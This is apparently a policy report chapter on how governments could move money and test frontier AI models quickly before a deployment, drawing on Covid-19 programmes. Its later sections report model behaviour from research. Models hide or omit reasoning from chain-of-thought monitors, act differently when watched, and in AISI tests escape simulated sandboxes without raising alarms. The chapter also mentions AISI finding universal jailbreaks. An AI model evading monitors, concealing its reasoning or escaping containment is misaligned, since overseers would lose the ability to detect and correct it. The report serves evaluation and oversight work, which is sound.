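Its successor, the AI Security Institute, can now test leading companies' models and publish what it finds, though it cannot stop a release. A government that has no such body when a warning arrives should probably ask the British institute or an experienced nonprofit for help before trying to found its own. Even with money, a prime minister's backing and a famous advisory board, the British needed about six months after the announcement to produce research they could show.

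### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, is the usual model for a government that wants to move fast. The government announced it on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the defence and health departments, with a goal of 300 million doses, the first available by January 2021. Developing a vaccine typically takes ten years or more, as HSToday noted at the time. Americans received the first doses outside trials on 14 December, 213 days after the announcement. The 1976 swine flu programme took 191 days, but its manufacturers were adapting a vaccine they already produced every year.

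The programme saved time at several separate points, which GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) sets out. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is the present name of Ahart's old agency.)

Officials supported six vaccines built on three platforms, which are technologies that can each be used for many different vaccines. Two of the platforms were expected to be fast but had never produced a licensed vaccine, and the third was proven. If each vaccine had a 50% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 98%. If vaccines on the same platform all succeeded or failed together, it would be 88%, and with a single platform it would be 50%. The variety of platforms therefore mattered more than the number of candidates. By late March 2021, three of the six vaccines had emergency authorisation, and one had not begun its final trials.

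Vaccine trials normally run in three phases, from a small safety study to a large test of whether the vaccine works, with long reviews in between. Every company that had begun the third phase by January 2021 did so before finishing the first. One company said it reviewed its second-phase data in three weeks instead of the usual six months. At least half of the companies also began human trials before completing certain animal studies. All six still collected early safety data from a small group of people before moving on to thousands.

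Companies began large-scale production of COVID-19 vaccines while trials were under way, even though the doses would have been worthless if the vaccines failed. Between March and November 2020, the US government awarded an estimated $12.8 billion for development, manufacture and an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). To limit its losses, it set payment and termination terms that would apply if a vaccine was not approved.

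Paying for a product before anyone knows whether it works is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, where p is the chance that it works, B is the benefit of having it earlier and C is the money lost if it fails. A product with a one in five chance of working justifies the payment if having it earlier is worth more than four times the possible loss. The benefit easily exceeded that threshold in a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a week. An AI agency could apply the same calculation to three rival methods of testing a model, and pay for all three before anyone knows which will work.

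**One leadership could use two departments' resources.** The Defense Department awarded contracts on the health department's behalf. About $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 went through agreements whose terms the parties could negotiate for each project. Having one programme also made it easier to get help with small problems from other parts of government. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the military lent two plants 16 people to serve as quality inspectors until the plants could hire their own.

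Some manufacturers waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Under the Defense Production Act, officials put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, which required the suppliers to fill those orders ahead of unrated ones.

This speed depended on earlier research. All six companies told GAO that experience with their platforms had helped them with steps they would normally repeat for each vaccine. Janssen had used the same platform for an Ebola vaccine. Another company had more than ten earlier toxicology studies, so it saw no need for separate ones on its Covid-19 vaccine. Researchers had also tried overlapping trials during an Ebola epidemic in Africa. The government improvised the partnership and most of the contracts in 2020, but the platforms, the Defense Production Act and the procedure for emergency authorisation already existed.

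The programme, to which officials had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021, also missed its production goal. By the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what two of them had contracted to supply by the end of March. Local distribution went badly at first because states often did not know how many doses were coming or when. GAO had recommended in September 2020 that the health department set a time frame for a national distribution plan. As in 1976, officials gave the last steps less attention than the first ones.

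Britain's Vaccine Taskforce used many of the same methods on a smaller scale. The government created it in April 2020 and soon appointed Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, as its chair, reporting to the prime minister. The taskforce ordered several types of vaccine before any had proved effective, and the first British patient outside a trial was vaccinated on 8 December, six days before the first American. Britain could get early doses without a programme as large as America's because it could place early orders with companies that others were also funding.

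### The Ventilator Challenge

Britain tried a similar approach with ventilators, but most arrived too late for the first wave. In early March 2020, planners thought the health service might need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators in a reasonable worst case. A survey of English hospitals had found at most 7,400 ventilators. On 16 March the government appealed to manufacturers, and more than 5,000 responded.

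When the first wave peaked four weeks later, the health service had roughly 10,900 ventilators. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020) shows where they had come from.

| Source | Machines in the week of 13 April 2020 |
|---|---|
| Already available to the health service | about 9,100 |
| Borrowed from the private sector | about 1,200 |
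| Newly bought by the health department | about 400 |
| Built through the Ventilator Challenge | about 200 |

Borrowing had supplied six times as many machines as the Challenge. Fortunately, the forecasts had been far too high. Around the peak, patients occupied 3,880 ventilator beds in England and 2,938 were empty. The Challenge delivered most of its machines later, reaching about 12,300 by the end of June. It eventually produced about 15,200, but only about 450 of them had gone to hospitals by September, according to BloombergQuint's *U.K. Ventilators Cost 569 Million Pounds. Most Are in Storage*.

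The organisers of the Ventilator Challenge used much the same method as Operation Warp Speed. They backed 17 participants, treated each as if it had already won, and paid for parts and factory space before the regulator had approved the designs. The Challenge cost £277 million, of which £113 million went on designs, components and capacity for ventilators that the government never bought. The National Audit Office nevertheless found that officials had kept adequate records and controlled costs where they could. Including all the failures, the ventilators cost about £18,300 each, less than the average price the health department paid on the world market.

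The Challenge did so little for the first wave because there was too little time, not because of waste. Approving a new ventilator normally takes 18 to 24 months, and even an exceptional effort could cut that to four weeks for at most a few machines. Officials also kept changing the specification. They first asked for something very basic, then for more sophisticated features as doctors learned how to treat the disease, and issued the final version on 10 April, days before the peak.

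All four designs that the government ordered came from existing products. Derek Hill, a professor who had been an unpaid adviser to some of the teams, told the Science Media Centre that scaling up existing designs had worked better than novel designs from talented teams with no experience of ventilators. The health department also fared better with established suppliers. It paid them about £20,000 for an intensive care ventilator, compared with an average of £30,100 for new suppliers, and only one of the many offers from middlemen after the appeal led to a purchase.

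The Challenge was still a reasonable precaution in mid-March, given what planners feared. But for an AI emergency with four weeks to go, the ventilator figures suggest that officials should first find out what they already have, then borrow, then buy more from suppliers they know. They should appeal to the public for new ideas last, and only if the results would still be useful after the deployment.

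### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The vaccine companies and the government both wanted the trials finished and the doses sold, and public money let the companies do this sooner. An AI developer may want to deploy a model sooner than the government thinks safe. In that case, paying it to go faster would make matters worse.

The comparison still holds for part of the work. A security company that repairs hospital software, or a laboratory that builds tests, gains from doing the job quickly and well. Governments can use standby contracts, at-risk payments and priority orders with such suppliers, much as they did in 2020. Using the Defense Production Act to compel a developer would be different and more contentious.

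Testing is harder because the developer has mixed interests. A good result helps it sell the model, but a bad one may delay the launch. Under Operation Warp Speed, Pfizer took no government money for development, only an order for 100 million doses at $19.50 each. The other five companies accepted development money and let officials into their factories. Officials told GAO that this funding gave them insight into development and manufacturing that they lacked with Pfizer. The largest AI developers can raise huge sums privately, so a government would probably struggle to buy the same insight from them.

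Developers sometimes agree to scrutiny. They promised the British taskforce deep access in 2023, and Anthropic has since agreed to embedded evaluators. But such promises are easiest to keep when no release depends on what testers find, so officials should get the terms in writing before there is a particular model to argue about. The terms should include what testers may see and publish.

The other difficulty is the experts' financial interests. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and much of their pay comes in shares or similar interests. US conflict-of-interest rules would often require them to sell these holdings or stand aside, which few will want to do for a few weeks' service. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that the government can ease this by designating short-term staff as special government employees, who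 face lighter restrictions, or by engaging them as contractors, to whom the rules do not apply in the same way.

Both make it easier to recruit people, but the conflict of interest remains. An engineer on leave from one developer has a reason to clear that company's model and a reason to delay a rival's, so moving people between cases does not solve the problem. Even without shares in a company, someone who expects to return to it in a month may not want to anger its managers. The US Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme, encourages companies to recommend early-career managers for temporary leave, as *Trump Administration Launches Tech Force to Recruit AI Talent for Government Modernization* describes. Although this may suit work on modernising an agency's software, it is a poor way to staff a decision about those same companies' models.

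An agency should let developers' staff explain the system, reproduce failures and correct factual errors, since they may be the only people who know how an unreleased model works. People with no stake in any developer should design the decisive tests and write the conclusions. They can come from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, which are also the organisations eligible for secondments. Few people qualify, and other governments and the developers will be seeking their help too. An agency that wants a dozen in an emergency should find out now which of them hold shares in developers, which have security clearances and whose employers would release them.

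## Moving money in days

Outside experts and suppliers usually need to be paid, but an ordinary research grant takes longer than the time available before most deployments. The funder writes a call for proposals, applicants write them, reviewers compare them and lawyers agree a contract. The winner often then has to hire people before work begins. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several funders cut these steps to weeks or days, with very different results.

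### Where the months go

The US government's research grants for small businesses are typical. *RADx Tech Viability and Steering Panels* (Tessier, Dempsey and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Officials check each application for completeness, scientists score it, and a second panel compares it with the programme's priorities and budget. This takes four to six months, and contracting and hiring come afterwards. An application takes 100 to 200 hours to prepare, and applicants and reviewers barely speak to each other, so a reviewer cannot resolve a doubt by calling the applicant.

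Funders can shorten some of these steps at little risk. Long proposals mostly help reviewers judge people they do not know, and requiring all reviewers to agree mostly protects the funder from embarrassment. Funders should be more careful with checks on the applicant's identity, reviewers' conflicts of interest and whether the work could hurt someone. The experience of 2020 suggests doing these checks faster or in advance, rather than dropping them.

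### Fast Grants

In early April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants to pay for Covid-19 research. They offered a form that took under 30 minutes, a decision within 48 hours and money a few days later. They launched about ten days after having the idea, according to their account in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*.

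The founders expected a few hundred applications but received 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 in total. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, each gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours, which works out to four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read every application that was funded, but strong support from one or two was enough. The first grants went out within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks because reviewers often wanted to look at earlier results. Over 2020 the founders raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants.

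Applications needed so little review partly because the founders had limited applicants to scientists who ran their own laboratories and were already working on Covid-19. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, also helped the founders. It already ran a fast grant programme in other fields, and it handled the money for less than 3% of the total.

The founders later surveyed the recipients, and 81 responded, fewer than a third of the number of grants. Of these, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. These figures probably overstate the effect, because recipients had reason to be kind to a funder they might approach again and could only guess what would have happened without the grant. Asking the thousands of rejected applicants whether they did the work anyway would be a better test. According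 to a16z's account, most recipients might have found the money eventually. The founders judge that they brought some important work forward by about six months but did not change the date of the vaccines. For a funder that needs results within weeks, though, a six-month delay would make the work nearly useless.

Fast Grants funded several American trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, mostly because university ethics boards were slow to approve them.

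### RADx: releasing money in stages

Fast Grants paid each grant after a few minutes' reading. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had far more money at risk when it launched RADx Tech in April 2020. The programme offered a share of up to $500 million to anyone who could bring a new Covid-19 test to market within months, and it released the money in stages.

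1. A panel of eight read every application, usually within two days, and NIH decided on average nine days after submission whether to go further.
2. A team of technical and business experts then spent about two weeks with the applicant, finding weaknesses in the plan and repairing them.
3. A larger panel of 19 judged the result. NIH's funding decision came on average 35 days after the application.
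4. Winners first received money for independent testing against agreed milestones. CIMIT's *Our Impact*, from the Boston consortium that ran the reviews, describes this stage as lasting a month.
5. Projects that passed received money for clinical studies, authorisation and manufacturing.

NIH's *RADx Tech* (2024) reports that the programme evaluated 1,042 proposals, dropped about 800 of them before the two-week examination, and paid to test 68 projects and deploy 50. One test won emergency authorisation within ten weeks of the launch, and 55 had won it by 2024. The programme was slower to reach its main goal of providing millions of easy-to-use tests a week by the end of summer 2020. By early August only seven projects had entered the last stage, and regulators did not authorise the first over-the-counter home test until December.

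Staging limited what NIH could lose on a bad project, but it used a lot of expert time. Some members of the first panel worked more than 40 hours a week for weeks. Tessier and colleagues, who helped run the reviews, say such experts were easy to recruit because everyone wanted to help in the pandemic. An AI funder could not count on the same willingness before a deployment that many experts do not regard as an emergency.

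The programme also started with an existing network for developing medical tests. The consortium had coordinated this network for more than two years, using methods it had refined over twenty years. NIH concluded that it should keep a "warm base" of such relationships between emergencies. As with Britain's ventilators, much of the added supply came from existing products. In 2021 NIH began independently checking tests already on sale abroad, and this accounted for about half of the increase in American testing capacity.

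### RECOVERY: a trial in nine days

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments on patients in hospital with Covid-19, got past the approvals that held up the American trials. Its leaders, Martin Landray and Peter Horby of Oxford, knew that trials for an Ebola epidemic had started only after the outbreak had passed. In the BMJ's *RECOVERY trial*, Landray said they wrote the protocol on a Tuesday and submitted it for ethical approval that Friday. The first patient joined on 19 March 2020, nine days after they wrote the protocol. Getting from protocol to first patient takes a year or 18 months in most trials, according to a colleague quoted in The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work*.

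The trial's organisers cut paperwork and added oversight. They measured one main outcome, whether a patient died within 28 days, and a short list of secondary ones. The committee that watched the data for signs of harm met every fortnight instead of every six to twelve months, according to the University of Oxford. This is a good model for other fast projects, because a committee that meets often can stop a mistake that a quick approval let through.

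By 4 May the trial had 10,000 patients. On 5 June, 87 days after the protocol, it found that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug many doctors were already prescribing, did not help. On 16 June, 98 days after the protocol, it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

| Patients | Given dexamethasone | Usual care only |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the trial | 2,104 | 4,321 |
| Died within 28 days | 482 (22.9%) | 1,110 (25.7%) |
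| Died, among those on ventilators | 29.3% | 41.4% |

Patients who needed neither oxygen nor a ventilator did not benefit. *The RECOVERY trial platform* explains that the comparison group was about twice as large as the treatment group because several drugs shared it, which made each comparison more precise. The overall difference was 2.8 percentage points, which a trial a tenth of the size would probably have missed. Many small, quick grants to separate hospitals might therefore have produced many inconclusive trials.

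The trial depended on conditions that money could not have created in March. Landray (2020) lists a national corps of research nurses whom the health service could redeploy, patient records it already held, and a single national approval that hospitals across Britain accepted. The organisers improvised the trial, but the 176 hospitals that eventually took part carried it out through a network the health service had spent years building.

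### The Paycheck Protection Program

The Paycheck Protection Program was far larger and had much weaker checks. It offered American small businesses loans that the government would forgive if they kept paying their staff. President Trump signed the program into law on 27 March 2020, lending began on 3 April, and the first $349 billion ran out within two weeks. Lenders moved that quickly by relying largely on what borrowers stated about themselves.

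In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, the agency in charge, estimated that more than $200 billion in pandemic aid had gone to potentially fraudulent recipients. That was at least 17% of the money in the Paycheck Protection Program and a sister programme of disaster loans. The Paycheck Protection Program accounted for about $64 billion, or 8% of its lending. Accounting Today's *Fraudulent COVID aid from the SBA* reports that the agency itself estimated only $36 billion for the two programmes together. The agency also estimated that 86% of the fraud happened in the first nine months, according to CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans*. By May 2023 investigators had obtained 529 convictions, and the government had seized or recovered nearly $30 billion.

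A slower programme would have done harm too, because many firms could not meet their next payroll. But a computer can do some checks quickly. GAO later looked for signs of fraud by comparing borrowers with a national database of new hires. The agency could not have done this because it had no access to the database. Somebody has to obtain the legal right to such data before the emergency.

Fast Grants needed few checks because its applicants were known scientists whose universities and publications anyone could look up. The Paycheck Protection Program, by contrast, lent to millions of businesses that nobody had vetted. An AI funder can be closer to Fast Grants' position if it decides beforehand whom it would pay.

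### How fast AI safety money moves

Some AI safety funders already work as fast as Fast Grants, but only for small sums. BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI risk, offers up to $20,000 through its *Rapid Grants*. The application takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. By late November 2026 BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 grants, or about $3,200 each. It favours people from its own courses and community, so it too knows many applicants in advance. Individual donors can be even faster. *Find funding fast*, from the funding platform Manifund, describes how the AI researcher Leo Gao launched a programme of $10,000 grants on the day he shared the plan for it.

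Larger grants take longer. BlueDot's *Grants* lists a decision time of about four weeks for new projects and media work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call of about $10 million in autumn 2026, promised final decisions within eight weeks. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* also promises decisions within eight weeks, but counts from quarterly deadlines, so an applicant who has just missed one can wait five months for a decision. The UK AI Security Institute ran two multi-stage programmes in 2025: the Challenge Fund, described in its *Grants*, and a larger one, described in *The Alignment Project*.

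The last column of the table assumes that someone applies, or the funder opens its call, 90 days before a deployment. It leaves out the time needed for contracts, payment and hiring.

| Fund | Usual size | Time to decision | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, rapid | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | 85 |
| BlueDot, seed and media | $20,000 to $200,000 | about 4 weeks | about 62 |
| Astralis Foundation | $100,000 to $2 million | up to 8 weeks | at least 34 |
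| Foresight Institute | $10,000 to over $300,000 | up to 8 weeks after a quarterly deadline | 34 or more just before a deadline, perhaps none just after |
| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | up to 10 weeks | at least 20 |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | 14 to 16 weeks from launch, as planned | none |

The Alignment Project announced its winners 205 days after its launch, a reasonable pace for long-term research but too slow to be of use when only weeks remain. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the date of the announcement as 20 February 2026. The project was not badly run. It drew more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and spent four weeks helping those applicants improve their proposals, much as RADx did. The fund had grown from £15 million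 to £27 million by the time the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the winners. A fund may also be closed when a warning comes. The February announcement promised another round in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

Payment terms can matter as much as the decision to fund. The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a researcher's salary for a month or two, but a three-person nonprofit may not be able to start work without an advance.

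Researchers can also receive computing power directly. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's service for training open-weight models. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, offered rapid funding for credits to use developers' models as part of a 2025 call worth about $40 million. A company can issue credits for its own service without building anything or hiring anyone, so credits are probably the fastest help available to a researcher who already has a test to run.

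### Whether money is what is missing

Small experiments on public models often need little money. BlueDot Impact's first 77 rapid grants came to just over $50,000. Most paid for computing and model credits, typically a few hundred dollars at a time, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Funders should hardly hesitate to approve grants this small.

The total money available for AI safety depends heavily on the AI companies themselves. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the next wave of donations was waiting for the companies to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so later that autumn. In October, before the sale, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies were to lose some 80% of their value within two years. One commenter was inclined to put it above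 10%. A crash would hurt many donors at once, though another commenter thought that money would also matter less if AI were slowing down. Before a transformative deployment, the companies' shares would more likely be rising, so there might be plenty of money to give but too few people ready to spend it well.

Reviewers can be scarcer than money. FAR.AI, a safety research group with a $12 million grant to distribute, said in *Grantmaking* that it limited its grants to researchers nominated by trusted experts because of "limited evaluation capacity". Experienced researchers are also scarce, but the Alignment Project's 800 applications do not show how scarce, because the institute may have turned down 740 weak proposals or may have run out of money for good ones.

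Researchers who want to study a model about to be deployed usually lack access to it, which a grant cannot buy unless the developer agrees. NSF, which funds much of America's university research, described a wider divide when it announced a joint programme called AI Forge, saying that companies have the largest models and the computing power while universities have the researchers. A funder with a developer among its donors could ask for access as part of the donation. It should then keep that developer from helping to choose the testers. Testers paid from OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, for example, would be in an awkward position when judging an OpenAI release.

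A funder can find out what is holding a project up by asking applicants what they would do on the first morning after the money arrived. Applicants who would start running tests need money. If others would first advertise a job or ask a developer for access, a grant will not speed up their work much.

### What a grant can deliver in 90 days

Suppose the deployment is 90 days away, and an existing fund decides in five days and pays in another five. The recipient then has 80 days. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about 11 weeks, so similar work would leave about three days to act on the findings, even if the evaluator already had access. If the results are to influence a release decision two weeks before launch, the recipient has 66 days, which is too short for a study of that length.

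An established team could use that time to test the nearest public model, try to break a safeguard that the new model will share, or repair flaws in widely used software. It could also drop a less urgent project so that it is ready to test the new model when it gets access. A new organisation would probably spend most of the 66 days recruiting. The Covid-19 programmes suggest similar limits. RADx had its first authorised test within 70 days, and RECOVERY had its first result on day 87, but its dexamethasone result would have come eight days too late.

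With so little time left, a fund can do more good by choosing projects quickly, even if it makes more mistakes. Suppose the deployment is 90 days away and a grant is worth the number of days of useful work it pays for before then. A fund that starts projects on day 10 and chooses well 40% of the time gets an average of 32 useful days per grant (0.4 × 80). A fund that starts them on day 60 gets at most 30, even if every project is good.

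The calculation assumes that a bad grant wastes only money. That is roughly true of a failed experiment on a public model, but not of a tool that attackers could use or a test that might reveal how to make a pathogen. The funder should get a security review before paying anything for such work, and can keep the review short by retaining a reviewer in advance. For ordinary projects, a funder can release the money in stages, as RADx did, but should keep paying while it reviews each milestone. If work stops for a week at each of three reviews, the project loses 21 of its 80 days.

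## Testing a system in weeks

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model while the results can still change what its developer does with it. An established team that already has money and access can finish a useful one in about a month. The team may well find a dangerous ability in that time, but it will rarely be able to rule one out.

### The stages and how long they take

Testing a system has seven stages: agreeing terms of access, choosing threats, eliciting the model's full ability, running the tests, interpreting the results, reporting, and deciding what to do. Evaluators usually publish how long the whole exercise took rather than each stage, but the dates from 2025 and 2026 show roughly which stages take the most time.

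Getting access is often the slowest stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with the first four on 16 November, 65 days later. One of them, the nonprofit Transluce, could not start until early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The company and the testers have to agree on which versions of the model the testers get, whether the company will switch off the model's safeguards, whether testers can read the model's written reasoning, and what they may publish. Switching off the safeguards matters because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out, and someone may later get past the refusal.

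Testers can choose threats in a day or two if they have a list ready. Ten days after Altman's promise, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas for outsiders to examine. A developer's list is a reasonable start, but testers who adopt it whole will miss the threats the developer missed. A small team can probably cover only two or three threats in a month, so it should pick those where the result could change the decision. If a company will restrict a model's hacking abilities whatever the tests find, another hacking test adds little.

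Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task when given a plain instruction, then succeed with better tools, more time or some extra training on similar problems. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers were rushed. Testers can check whether the score is still rising as they put in more effort. If it is, the model's real ability is higher than the measured score.

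How long tests take depends on what the testers are looking for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models. The next generation took several hours, but AISI still found some bypass in every system it tested. Studying how a model behaves in training and daily use takes far longer. Transluce has six weeks, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. But the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers of its o3 model less than a week. Two years earlier, testers of GPT-4 had six months.

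It is easy to underestimate how long interpretation and reporting take. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about 11 weeks, including the company's redactions. According to Constantin, OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a software flaw, but in a short window it can push publication past the deployment. Testers should agree in advance to tell the decision-makers about any serious finding within a day and write the full report afterwards.

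The last stage can also take weeks: OpenAI spent at least 22 days on its decision about Astra.

The last column of this table gives an illustrative plan of what a team would have to do to finish in 30 days.

| Stage | Published example | Days in a 30-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agree access | 65 days, OpenAI's first embedded assessors | 2, using terms signed earlier |
| Choose threats | 10 days, OpenAI's list of priorities | 2 |
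| Elicit full ability | No separate figure | 6 |
| Run the tests | Hours for a jailbreak; six weeks to four months for whole studies of alignment | 10 |
| Interpret | Part of METR's 11 weeks | 4 |
| Report | Part of METR's 11 weeks | 3 |
| Decide | 22 days, OpenAI's Astra | 3 |

If the team had to negotiate access for 65 days first, the same plan would take 93 days. In the earlier example, where the deployment comes 30 to 120 days after the warning, the plan's chance of finishing in time would fall from 100% to 30%.

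### What a few weeks can show

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated company network, and it has a one in ten chance of succeeding each time. In thirty independent attempts, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough to show that the model can do it.

A run of failures proves much less. If a model fails all of n attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3/n. After 300 failures, the rate could still be close to 1%. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail all 300 about 74% of the time. If a company then ran it as 1,200 agents, about the number in OpenAI's July incident, and each tried once, the chance of at least one success would be 70%. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success.

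Running more attempts solves only part of the problem, because the 3/n rule applies only to the instructions and tools the testers used. After a release, thousands of people will try other methods for months. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing.

Some negative results are still useful. If testers spend two weeks of serious effort and cannot get a model through even the first steps of an attack, the model is probably some way from completing it. A failure is much weaker evidence of this when the model completes nine steps out of ten. A good report therefore gives how far short the model fell and how hard the testers tried. Officials can treat a positive result as grounds for restricting the model, but they should not remove safeguards on the basis of a negative result alone.

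### Why alignment is harder to test than ability

A model's alignment is the extent to which it pursues what its developers and users intend. Testers can measure ability by setting a task and checking the result, but alignment depends on what the model does when it has a choice, including in situations that nobody can reproduce in a laboratory. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

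A pass is therefore informative only if a misaligned model would probably have failed. Suppose the testers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes. A pass lowers that chance only to about 8% if a misaligned model would pass 80% of the time, but to about 1% if it would pass 10% of the time. Usually nobody knows how likely a misaligned model would be to pass.

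One way around this is to look at how the model reached its answer. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second model can monitor that text or the actions that follow. AISI tracked how well such monitoring works while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

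*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

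In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of all its test episodes, so if refusals were equally common in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of episodes there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These results show what models can do when told to, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI had no figures for how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use. But the report found that models sometimes behaved differently when someone was monitoring them.

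OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) also found that better-trained base models could do more reasoning without writing it down, and that later stages of training could give models more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but together they suggest that written reasoning will become less useful as evidence. Testers should check that a monitor still works on each new model before relying on it.

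They should also ask for records of internal use. A company whose staff have used a model for two months has far more evidence of its ordinary behaviour than a four-week test could produce, and that use gave the model fewer cues that it was being tested.

### The American pre-release window

A draft US executive order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days with the most capable models before any wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early unsigned version would have made the review mandatory. President Trump abandoned the May draft and on 2 June signed Executive Order 14409, which asks for up to 30 days and lets developers decide whether to take part. Thirty days is enough only for something like the plan in the table, whereas 90 would have allowed a study as long as METR's and left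 about two weeks to act on it.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer that volunteers to take part can then give the government access before the model goes to selected outside users, known as trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that the government has no veto under this arrangement and developers keep control of the release date. Developers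 also have to negotiate what they will hand over, so some of the delays over access terms may recur.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways the review could miss risks: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The review would also miss a model kept for internal use, because the 30 days come before a planned release. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could greatly speed up AI research without crossing that threshold.

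Officials met their deadline of 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that talks on the next steps had begun, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, though the framework itself was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

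Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that Protect Democracy had sued over the missing details. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left and right that wanted the text released, and noted that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview that the large companies received. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. By 15 September Protect Democracy had obtained 132 pages of records, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

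### One agency as author and examiner

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and defence contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for funding.

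The proposal acknowledges that another assessor would add time, a serious drawback in a 30-day review. The centres could avoid most of the delay by examining the benchmark between model releases, checking whether the tasks are hard enough, whether the threshold makes sense and whether the NSA's testers elicit as much from the models as they should. When a new model arrived, the centres could work alongside the agency instead of starting after it had finished.

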